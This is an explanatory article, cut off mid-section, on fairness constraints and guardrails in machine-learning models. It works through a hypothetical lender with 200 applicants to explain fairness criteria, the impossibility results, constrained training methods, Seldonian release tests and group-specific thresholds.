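# Fairness constraints and guardrails in machine-learning models: how they work and what they cost

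## What a fairness constraint asks of a model

A fairness constraint sets a condition on how a machine-learning model's outputs are distributed across groups of people, such as men and women. The model must meet the condition exactly or within a tolerance. Lenders, employers, courts and advertising platforms use models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, do well in a job, be arrested again or click on an ad, and they act on the estimates. A constraint is one way to limit how unevenly the results fall on different groups.

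*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could meet all of them. The argument revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both findings held for the same tool.

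### A lender with 200 applicants

A model gives each case a score, usually an estimated probability of some outcome. The operator chooses a threshold, and cases that score above it get the positive decision. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the standard reason for a threshold of one half: if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, it produces the fewest mistakes. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set the threshold higher.

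Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or race, used to compare outcomes. Each score is an estimated probability of repaying, and the estimates are right on average in both groups. For example, 40 people in A have a score of 0.8, and 32 of them would repay.

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
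|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 46 |

The share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true is its base rate, here 0.60 for A and 0.46 for B. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate part of this table.)

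With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 70 people in group A and 40 in group B. Of the 200 decisions, 140 (70%) are correct. Accuracy is also 70% within each group, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find no difference between them.

The lender's rule doesn't use group membership, yet the approval gap is still 30 points. Deleting the protected attribute from the data would rarely help, because other features carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when it was written. One such feature reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains a great many, and together they identify gender fairly well.

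### The criteria and their values

Write $D=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity means that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender's rates are 0.70 and 0.40. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group rate minus the lowest. The lender's difference is therefore 0.30. A constraint with a tolerance would cap that difference at, say, 0.05.

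The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates, with one group as the reference:

$$\frac{\Pr(D=1 \mid G=B)}{\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A)} = \frac{0.40}{0.70} = 0.57$$

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) brought this ratio into computer science with a cutoff of 0.80. The cutoff comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines, which a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 called unlawful, according to OPM, the federal personnel office. The lender's ratio of 0.57 is well below the cutoff.

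Both measures ignore who would repay, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity on that ground in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could approve the 40 best-scored people in A and 40 people chosen at random from B. The approval rates would match, but 32 of those approved in A would repay and only about 18 of those in B. Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out even a flawless model. A lender who knew the future would approve the 60 people in A and the 46 in B who would repay. The ratio of approval rates would be 0.77, which also fails the four-fifths rule.

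Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. It requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and equal approval rates among those who would not:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ the quantity is the true positive rate. The lender approves 50 of the 60 repayers in A (0.83) and 28 of the 46 in B (0.61), a gap of 22 points. For $y=0$ it is the false positive rate. The lender approves 20 of the 40 defaulters in A (0.50) and 12 of the 54 in B (0.22), a gap of 28 points. Both gaps favour A. Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same paper, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one. The lender misses it by 22 points.

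Which error hurts the person depends on the decision. In lending, a false negative hurts an applicant who is refused a loan they would have repaid. In the COMPAS case, the "positive" label is high risk, so a false positive hurts a defendant who is labeled high risk but would not have reoffended.

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. Among cases with score $s$, a share $s$ should turn out positive, in every group:

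$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s$$

The lender's scores are exactly calibrated by construction. Predictive parity is a related criterion that compares the share of approved people who repay, called the positive predictive value (PPV), across groups. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. The lender's PPV is 50 of 70 (71%) in A and 28 of 40 (70%) in B, because a larger share of A's approved applicants scored 0.8.

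| Measure at threshold 0.5 | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Share of decisions correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Someone defending this lender would quote the bottom two rows, while a critic would quote the top three. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off its readers most need to see.

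All of these criteria depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, so Hardt and colleagues call them oblivious. Two lenders could have identical statistics for different reasons, one because of real differences in income and the other because of a badly recorded variable, and none of the criteria could be used to distinguish between the two lenders.

### Why the criteria conflict

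It would be natural to hope that a better model could close every gap at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it generally cannot, using an identity that follows from the definitions alone. With $p$ for the base rate and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

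For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.50, as counted. To see the conflict, raise the lender's threshold to 0.7. Only people at 0.8 get loans now, so the PPV is exactly 0.80 in both groups and predictive parity holds. The middle factor is then 0.25 for everyone. What remains is the base rate, and the identity fixes the false positive rate at 0.375 times the true positive rate in A but at 0.213 times in B. If the true positive rates were equal, the false positive rates could not be, unless the lender approved nobody. (The actual pairs are 0.53 and 0.20 in A, 0.35 and 0.07 in B.)

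Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, with records on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The tool was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above on its ten-point scale, so with different base rates, its error rates had to differ between the groups. This explains the dispute but doesn't settle whether the tool was fair. The base rates also depend on what gets recorded, and "reoffended" in such data usually means that the police arrested the person again.

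Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the parallel result for scores before any threshold is applied. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with a positive outcome, and the same for people with a negative outcome. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

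The proof is short enough to run on the lender. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who repay, 60 in A and 46 in B. Let $x$ be the average score of those who would default and $y$ the average score of those who would repay, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Then

$$40x + 60y = 60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 54x + 46y = 46$$

These are two different lines, and they cross only at $x=0$, $y=1$, where every defaulter scores zero and every repayer scores one. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide. The lender's repayers average 0.67 in A and 0.57 in B, and its defaulters average 0.50 in A and 0.37 in B. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who estimates probabilities by hand.

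Demographic parity fits in no better. A group's approval rate is its true positive rate weighted by the base rate plus its false positive rate weighted by the remainder. Under equalized odds the gap between the lender's approval rates would therefore be

$$(0.60 - 0.46) \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

This is zero only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, which makes the score useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise concludes that requiring both leads to random selection. Parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores must average 0.60 in one group and 0.46 in the other. Smola and Smola combine these pairwise results. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of three conditions. It can have the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution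 in both groups within each outcome, or the same meaning in both groups at each value.

Their main theorem goes further and shows that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria will violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but it is weaker evidence of injustice, because the violated criterion may be some statistical difference between the groups that nobody has reason to object to.

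These results concern exact equality, and constraints that allow some tolerance are easier to satisfy together. Suppose the lender brought both groups to a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.35, which its scores allow if it decides some cases at random. By the formula, the approval gap would be less than 5 points, and the disparate impact ratio would rise to 0.92. However, 74% of approved applicants in A would repay, against 62% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Coming close to meeting all three is easier for a lender whose groups' base rates differ by 14 points than for one whose groups differ by 40.

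Someone therefore has to choose among the criteria, and the best guide is how the score will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against one threshold. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive locks up a person who would not have offended. According to Fairlearn, the criteria conflict because people understand fairness differently, and no mathematical method will resolve that.

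### Constraints, guardrails and people

Once the lender has picked a measure and a limit, one way to use them is as a constraint on the model's outputs. Suppose the disparate impact ratio must be at least 0.80. If the lender keeps its 70 approvals in A, it needs 56 in B, which is 16 more than now. These would come from the 30 people with the next-highest score, 0.4. Each is more likely to default than to repay, so approving them to meet the constraint lowers accuracy. The lender could also reach the same ratio by cutting A's approvals to 50 and leaving B's at 40. This is leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while no group gains.

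A guardrail is a limit on outcomes that blocks a model, overrides a decision or calls in a person when it is crossed. The lender could keep its rule unchanged, compute the ratio every month and suspend automatic refusals whenever it drops below 0.80. At 0.57, the suspension would start immediately, but it would not show which refusals were wrong, or whether the cause was the model, the data or a change in who was applying. A model that meets a constraint on last year's applicants can still cross a guardrail on this year's, so an operator may well want both.

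Descriptions of these systems often include a promise of "human review", which can mean either of two jobs, and staffing one doesn't get the other done. The first is investigating the whole system after an alert. A team examines rates, data sources and thresholds across thousands of decisions and can retrain or withdraw the model, but applicants already refused stay refused unless the lender reopens their files. The second is reviewing a single case. A loan officer decides one application, perhaps better than the model would have, but can't detect a 30-point gap in approval rates from it, because a rate is calculated over many decisions.

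Training is one of four points at which an operator can intervene. The developer can add a constraint to what the learning algorithm optimises, or alter the data first. Feldman and colleagues alter the data so that the remaining features no longer reveal the protected attribute. A guardrail at this stage is a release test, which a model fails if its gap is too large.

Post-processing changes a model's scores, or the decisions based on them, without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues designed their method to work this way. The operator needs data on how score, group and outcome are related to set the method up, but then needs only each applicant's score and group to apply it. A bank that buys its scores from another company could use the method, provided the bank knows each applicant's group and is allowed to act on it.

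While the system runs, a fairness monitor can track the gap in its decisions and raise an alert when the gap exceeds a limit. A fairness shield can override individual decisions to keep the gap within a limit.

The last point is referral, or deferral, where the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Suppose the lender referred everyone at 0.4 and 0.6, the scores nearest its threshold. Although it would refer the same number from each group, 50 people, the model would approve 40 of the remaining 50 in A and 20 of the remaining 50 in B, a ratio of 0.50, which is worse than before. The final approval rates could be anywhere from 40% to 90% in A and from 20% to 70% in B, depending on the loan officers' decisions.

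## Building the constraint into training, and refusing to release a model that fails

Training a model means choosing its parameters, written $w$, to make a loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's scores are from the recorded outcomes. A fairness constraint built into training keeps that goal but rules out parameters that leave too large a gap between groups:

$$\min_w \; L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta(w)| \le \varepsilon$$

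Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\Delta(w)$ is the gap on the training data. For demographic parity it is the difference between two approval rates,

$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau] \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

where $s_i$ is a person's score, $\tau$ is the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. For the lender with 200 applicants, $\Delta$ is 0.30.

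The brackets make this hard to solve. Most training algorithms improve a model through many small changes, each following the slope of the loss, and a yes/no decision has no useful slope. With a threshold of 0.5, raising an applicant's score from 0.41 to 0.49 leaves the decision unchanged, but a further rise to 0.51 flips it. A developer can replace the decision with a smooth function, or rearrange the problem so that ordinary training never has to handle the gap directly.

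### Penalties and smooth stand-ins

The simplest approach moves the gap into the loss:

$$\min_w \; L(w) + \mu \, \tilde{\Delta}(w)^2$$

The tilde marks a smooth version of the gap, and $\mu$ sets how heavily a large gap is penalised. Standard training software can minimise this objective without modification. But a developer who wants a gap of at most 0.05, say, cannot set that limit directly and has to find a suitable $\mu$ by trial.

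Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, found that a heavier penalty did not always produce a smaller gap. They attributed this to the optimisation problem getting harder to solve as the penalty grows. Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, had similar trouble on Adult, a benchmark of US census records in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on a linear model. Accuracy fell from 83% to 75%, and the model missed the fairness limit at all three weights.

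Zafar and colleagues proposed a constraint in 2017 that is easier to solve. It limits the covariance between group membership and the distance of a person's score from the threshold:

$$\left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (g_i - \bar{g})\, d_i \right| \le c$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B, $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g_i$, and $d_i$ is positive above the threshold and negative below it. For linear models the constraint is convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

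However, as Khatti and colleagues show, the covariance is just the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by $n_A n_B / N^2$. The lender's average scores are 0.60 and 0.46, so its covariance is one quarter of 0.14, or 0.035. Equal averages don't imply equal approval rates. Suppose 80 people in A score 0.6 and 20 score 0.1, while 20 people in B score 0.9 and 80 score 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, so the covariance is zero, but the lender approves 80% of A and 20% of B.

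Another common stand-in is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The sigmoid is bounded, which helps, but it is almost flat near the threshold. An applicant who scores 0.8 is 0.3 above the lender's threshold and counts as 0.57 of an approval, while one who scores 0.2 counts as 0.43. Averaging these fractions within each group gives 0.52 for A and 0.49 for B, a gap of 0.035 before rounding. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.05 would already be satisfied, so training would leave the real gap of 0.30 untouched.

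Khatti and colleagues propose using a steeper curve and replacing the penalty with a hard limit. To steepen the curve, they either multiply the distance by 50 before applying the sigmoid or use a smoothed step, a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. With the steeper sigmoid, the lender's stand-in gap is 0.299, almost exactly the real gap.

The general rule is easy to derive. If every stand-in value is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, each group's approval rate is off by at most $\gamma$, so the real gap can exceed the stand-in gap by at most $2\gamma$. (The paper states this bound with $\gamma$ instead of $2\gamma$, which is too tight. If everyone in A has a value of 0.6 and everyone in B has 0.4, then $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the stand-in gap is 0.2, but the real gap is 1.)

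In their experiments, they set a minimum disparate impact ratio as the target. With the ordinary sigmoid, the trained model's ratio fell well short of it, but once they steepened the curves, the ratio closely matched the target on both the Adult dataset and a dataset of law students.

The loss of accuracy depended on how much the ratio had to rise. On the law data, the unconstrained ratio was already between 0.7 and 0.8, and a minimum of 0.8 left accuracy at 90%. On the Adult data, the unconstrained ratio was only 0.3 to 0.4, and accuracy with the same minimum was 81%, compared with about 86% for unconstrained models in other studies of the same data. Adding a second constraint, called equal impact, lowered accuracy to 76%. That is no better than predicting a low income for everyone, because about three in four people in the data have one.

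All of this assumes the developer knows each person's group. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, train a penalised model without that information. On the Adult dataset, they estimate gender from age, marital status and relationship status, then remove the part of every feature that the estimate predicts. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on any remaining link between its scores and the estimated gender.

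| Model on Adult | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.046 |
| Constraint using recorded gender | 0.845 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| Penalty using estimated gender | 0.837 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

The parity gap fell by about a third and accuracy by two points. Lin and Booth describe the change in the parity gap as an improvement of about 50%, which their figures don't support. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the standard deviation across five random splits of the data was 0.039, twice the size of the drop. The parity figure for their own method is not exactly comparable with the other rows, because it is a related measure, the mean distance between groups. Still, a rough guess at gender did about as well as the recorded value, which is encouraging.

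### Turning the constraint into weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs on the same data, with the examples weighted differently each time, and don't use smooth approximations of the constraints. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the method as a game between a learner, which trains models, and an auditor, which increases the penalty on whichever constraint the latest model violates most.

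The first step is to write the constraint as inequalities. Fairlearn's *Reductions*, the guide to the toolkit's version of the method, compares each group's rate with the overall rate, using one inequality to limit how far the group can be above it and another to limit how far below. The lender's overall approval rate is 0.55, so A is 0.15 above it and B is 0.15 below. If a developer sets the tolerance to 0.05, one group can be 0.05 above the overall rate and the other 0.05 below, so the groups can be 0.10 apart.

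With only two groups it is simpler to follow a single inequality, that A's approval rate $r_A$ may exceed B's rate $r_B$ by at most 0.05. The auditor attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to it, and the learner minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda\,(r_A - r_B - 0.05)$$

Both parts of this expression are sums over applicants, so the multiplier can be converted into a weight on each training case. When each group makes up half the data, the weights are as follows.

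| Training case | Weight | Weight at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, group A | $1 - 2\lambda$ | 0.8 |
| Defaulted, group A | $1 + 2\lambda$ | 1.2 |
| Repaid, group B | $1 + 2\lambda$ | 1.2 |
| Defaulted, group B | $1 - 2\lambda$ | 0.8 |

Training now penalizes a mistaken refusal more in B than in A, and a mistaken approval less. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can train on this data without being given the constraint.

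Suppose the lender's features reveal each applicant's group. The learner's best response is then a threshold of $0.5 + \lambda$ in A and $0.5 - \lambda$ in B. While $\lambda$ is below 0.1, these thresholds change no decisions, because nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The gap stays at 0.30, which is 0.25 over the limit.

The auditor then multiplies $\lambda$ by $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28. (The algorithm is called exponentiated gradient after this kind of update. This version is simplified to one multiplier and a step size of 1.) If $\lambda$ starts at 0.05, it rises to 0.064, 0.082 and then 0.106. At that point the learner refuses everyone in A who scores 0.6 and approves everyone in B who scores 0.4. The new model approves 40 people in A and 70 in B, so the gap is now 0.30 in B's favour, and accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. The auditor cuts $\lambda$ to 0.075, and the learner returns to the first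 model.

The two models keep alternating, and over many rounds the first appears about 58% of the time and the second about 42%. The method outputs a random mixture of the two, so the system picks one at random in those proportions for each new applicant. The expected gap is $0.58 \times 0.30 - 0.42 \times 0.30$, or 0.05 with unrounded proportions. Expected accuracy is 67.5%, the highest that these scores allow at that gap.

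The drawback is that two people with identical files can receive different answers, since an applicant in A who scores 0.6 gets a loan 58% of the time. *FIFA* (2022) describes a second version of the method, grid search, which trains one model for each of a list of multipliers and keeps the one with the best trade-off. The resulting model is deterministic, but the search is practical only with a few constraints. It would also do badly for this lender. Multipliers below 0.1 leave the gap at 0.30 in A's favour, those between 0.1 and 0.3 produce a gap of 0.30 in B's favour, and larger ones lead the learner to refuse everyone in A and approve everyone in B. The search would miss the single model that has no gap, which keeps A's 70 approvals and approves everyone in B who scores at least 0.4. In real data, scores are usually spread more evenly, so the jumps are smaller.

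According to Fairlearn, a model trained this way can make decisions without the protected attribute. In that case, the learner can move the two thresholds apart only to the extent that the other features predict group membership.

### Changing the labels

A developer can also leave the loss alone and change what the model learns to predict. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels*, assume that behind each recorded label there is a target label, and that targets are positive at the same rate in every group. The developer chooses that rate, $t$. In a group whose base rate $b$ is below $t$, every positive label stays positive, and a share of the negative labels becomes positive:

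$$\frac{t-b}{1-b}$$

When a group's base rate $b$ is above $t$, all its negative labels stay negative, but only a share $t/b$ of its positive labels stays positive.

If the lender's target rate is 0.53, halfway between its base rates, 7 of the 54 defaults in B (13%) become positive and 7 of the 60 repaid loans in A become negative. The method adjusts the probability that the model assigns to each recorded outcome, without picking out which 7 change in either group. For someone in B with a positive target, the chance of a recorded repayment is 0.46/0.53, or 87%, so a recorded default counts less heavily against a model that predicted a positive target.

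The target rate also sets a ceiling on accuracy, measured against the original labels. If a share $q$ of applicants belong to B, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - q\,|t - b_B| - (1-q)\,|t - b_A|$$

The lender's two groups are the same size, so accuracy can be at most 93% at any target between 0.46 and 0.60. If only 20% of applicants belonged to B, a target of 0.60 would raise that maximum to 97%, because the model would have to depart from the recorded labels only in the smaller group. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it fairer to set the target at the average of the two base rates, so that accuracy can be the same in both groups.

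Whether it makes sense to correct training labels depends on what they record. In hiring data, for example, the label may be a past hiring decision, which may have been biased, rather than whether the person turned out to be a good employee. Correcting such a label is reasonable. It is harder to justify treating a loan default as an error, and a model trained as if some defaults were repayments will approve people who are likely to default.

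They compared several methods on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. One was an older technique by Kamiran and Calders (2012) for adjusting the training data.

| Method | Ratio of positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no constraint | 0.52 | 0.898 |
| Target labels, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.886 |
| Target labels, Gaussian process | 0.87 | 0.902 |
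| Zafar and colleagues, two versions | 0.77 and 0.74 | 0.853 and 0.897 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.900 |
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.96 | 0.900 |

The older technique came closest to parity and lost no accuracy. But the researchers had removed people from the test set until both groups had the same share of high earners, which lets a model satisfy demographic parity while losing less accuracy. The results are therefore little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on ordinary data.

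Detassis and colleagues also change labels, but repeatedly. Their method first trains a model in the usual way. A constraint solver, a general-purpose optimisation program, then looks for a new set of labels that satisfies the fairness limit exactly while staying close to both the original labels and the model's predictions. The model is retrained on the new labels, and the cycle repeats, 15 times in their experiments. If the predictions already meet the limit, the solver looks for labels nearer the originals, to recover some accuracy. Because the solver runs separately from the model, it can handle yes/no decisions directly, and the constraint doesn't have to be built into the model's training step.

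One test on the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, required an index of group differences to fall to a fifth of its value in the data. Repeatedly changing the labels and retraining brought a neural network close to that limit, but its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.1%. A single round of changing the labels and training did better, meeting the limit on average with 86.5% accuracy. Repetition seems to help when the limit is hard to reach. In some other tasks, which required a model to use every class about equally often, a single round missed the limit badly.

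The method is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, even on the training data. On the Adult dataset, the network's measured constraint violation was about one and a half times as high for people it had not trained on as for those it had. The other methods described so far in this section have the same problem with new data, because each controls a gap measured on the training sample, while the lender cares about the next thousand applicants.

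### Refusing to release a model that fails

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, address this by putting the requirement on the algorithm instead of the model. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the model the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures the behaviour to be avoided. For a limit on a group gap, $g$ is the true gap minus the limit. The user chooses $g$ and also $\delta$, the acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the limit.

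*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) describes open-source software for training models under fairness constraints. The software first splits the data into two parts that share no cases. It trains one candidate model on the first part, looking for good accuracy and a gap between groups that seems likely to pass the later test. It then runs the candidate on the second part and computes an upper bound on the gap that holds with the required confidence. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

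To see how much data this takes, suppose the lender wants 95% confidence that the difference in approval rates is at most 0.10, and the candidate's gap on the second part is 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 can be from its true mean:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{r} - r| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

There are two approval rates to estimate, so the lender allows each a 2.5% chance of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives

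$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n}}$$

In the worst case both estimates are off by $t$ in opposite directions, so the upper bound on the gap is $0.04 + 2t$.

| People per group in the test | $t$ | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.13 | No Solution Found |
| 2,500 | 0.030 | 0.10 (just under) | Model returned |
| 5,000 | 0.021 | 0.08 | Model returned |

The candidate model is the same in every row. With 1,000 people per group, the refusal means only that the lender has too little data to rule out unfairness. Below about 880 people per group, no model could pass this test, even with an observed gap of zero.

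Whether a model passes also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values in a fixed range, but that generality makes its margin wide. A bound from Student's t-test is tighter but assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. With approval rates near one half, the t-test bound would be about 0.08 for the 1,000-person test, and the lender would release the model that fails under Hoeffding's inequality.

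If a candidate model fails, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) rules out training another and testing it on the same data, because of the multiple comparisons problem. If each of 20 unfair models had a 5% chance of passing and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The paper's algorithm therefore tests only one candidate. To improve that candidate's chance of passing, the training stage estimates the bound on the training part of the data, doubles the margin to allow for overfitting, and looks for a model that would still pass.

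The 5% applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no model. If 90 of 100 runs ended in "No Solution Found", 5 of the 10 released models could exceed the limit without violating the guarantee.

In their main fairness experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions of regression kept the gap between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with roughly 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues also applied the idea to insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm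 never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

Hoag and colleagues tested the toolkit on artificial house prices, requiring similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary regression always returned a model, and that model always violated the requirement. The Seldonian version never violated it, but its predictions were less accurate, and it returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points.

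### Limits on later effects

A lender can satisfy a limit on approval rates and still leave people worse off, for example by approving loans they cannot repay. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian approach to such effects with an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). The user picks a later outcome, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, and requires that its average in each group be no lower under the new model than under the old one.

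The difficulty is that the data show what happened under the old model. ELF corrects for this by weighting each observed outcome by how much more or less likely the new model is to make the same decision:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\Pr(\text{decision under the new model})}{\Pr(\text{decision under the old model})}$$

If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one would approve them 80% of the time, the outcomes of those approved get a weight of 1.6. The weighted outcomes then go through the same kind of test as before. The method works only if the old model had some chance of making each decision the new one might make. For example, a bank that has never lent to people with low scores has no data on how loans affect them.

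The experiment used records of young people in the US foster care system. The model predicted whether each person would have a full-time job after leaving care, and Weber and colleagues required 90% confidence that later outcomes would not get worse for either White or Black youth. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated this requirement for either group. With fewer than 1,000 training cases it returned no model, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. At 1,000 cases its accuracy was 83%, while the competing methods exceeded 90%, but the gap shrank with more training data.

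Those competitors included the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the constraints of Zafar and colleagues, and an earlier Seldonian algorithm, each enforcing criteria such as demographic parity or equalized odds. All of them broke the limit for Black youth every time, but none had been given that limit to meet, which weakens this as evidence against them. A formula generated the later outcomes, and in the main test a positive prediction directly raised a person's outcome by a fixed amount. The experiment shows that ELF can enforce such a limit when predictions have a strong, simple effect. When the researchers weakened the effect, ELF returned a model less often because it could no longer separate the effect from noise.

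### When the population changes

The guarantee holds only if the people the model will score come from the same population as the data. Suppose the lender's model passes with approval rates of 50% in A and 46% in B. The next year, a new broker sends the lender many more low-scoring applicants from B, and B's rate falls to 38%. The gap grows to 0.12, which exceeds the limit, although the model hasn't changed and the test was correct when the lender ran it.

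Later effects make this worse, because measuring savings two years after a decision requires data that are at least two years old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that people may no longer respond to a loan as they did then. The new model can also change those responses. ELF assumes that a given decision has the same effect on a person whichever model makes it, which may not hold if a bank starts lending to many more people in one town. Hoag and colleagues suggest extending the toolkit with work by Giguere and colleagues (2022) on guarantees for cases where the training and deployment populations differ. Without such an extension, an operator has to monitor the gap after release.

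The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the user left out. A model that passes a test on approval rates for men and women may have a large gap in true positive rates, or a large gap between older and younger women. The user can add more constraints, but each needs its own bound, and the margins get wider if the lender wants 95% confidence in all of them together. With ten constraints and the 5% chance of error divided equally among them, the 5,000-person test would give a bound of 0.09 instead of 0.08. The size of the smallest group is often a larger obstacle, since a lender with 300 older women in its test data could not certify a limit of 0.10 for them.

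## Adjusting finished scores: group thresholds and matched distributions

A lender that can't retrain its model can still post-process the scores, most simply by giving each group its own threshold.

### A threshold for each group

Suppose the lender wants equal approval rates and still has money for 110 loans, so each group gets 55. In A, all 40 people at 0.8 get a loan, along with 15 of the 30 at 0.6. In B, all 40 people at 0.6 or above get one, along with 15 of the 30 at 0.4. The threshold moves up to 0.6 in A and down to 0.4 in B. The lender picks half the people at each threshold by lot, because their scores are identical.

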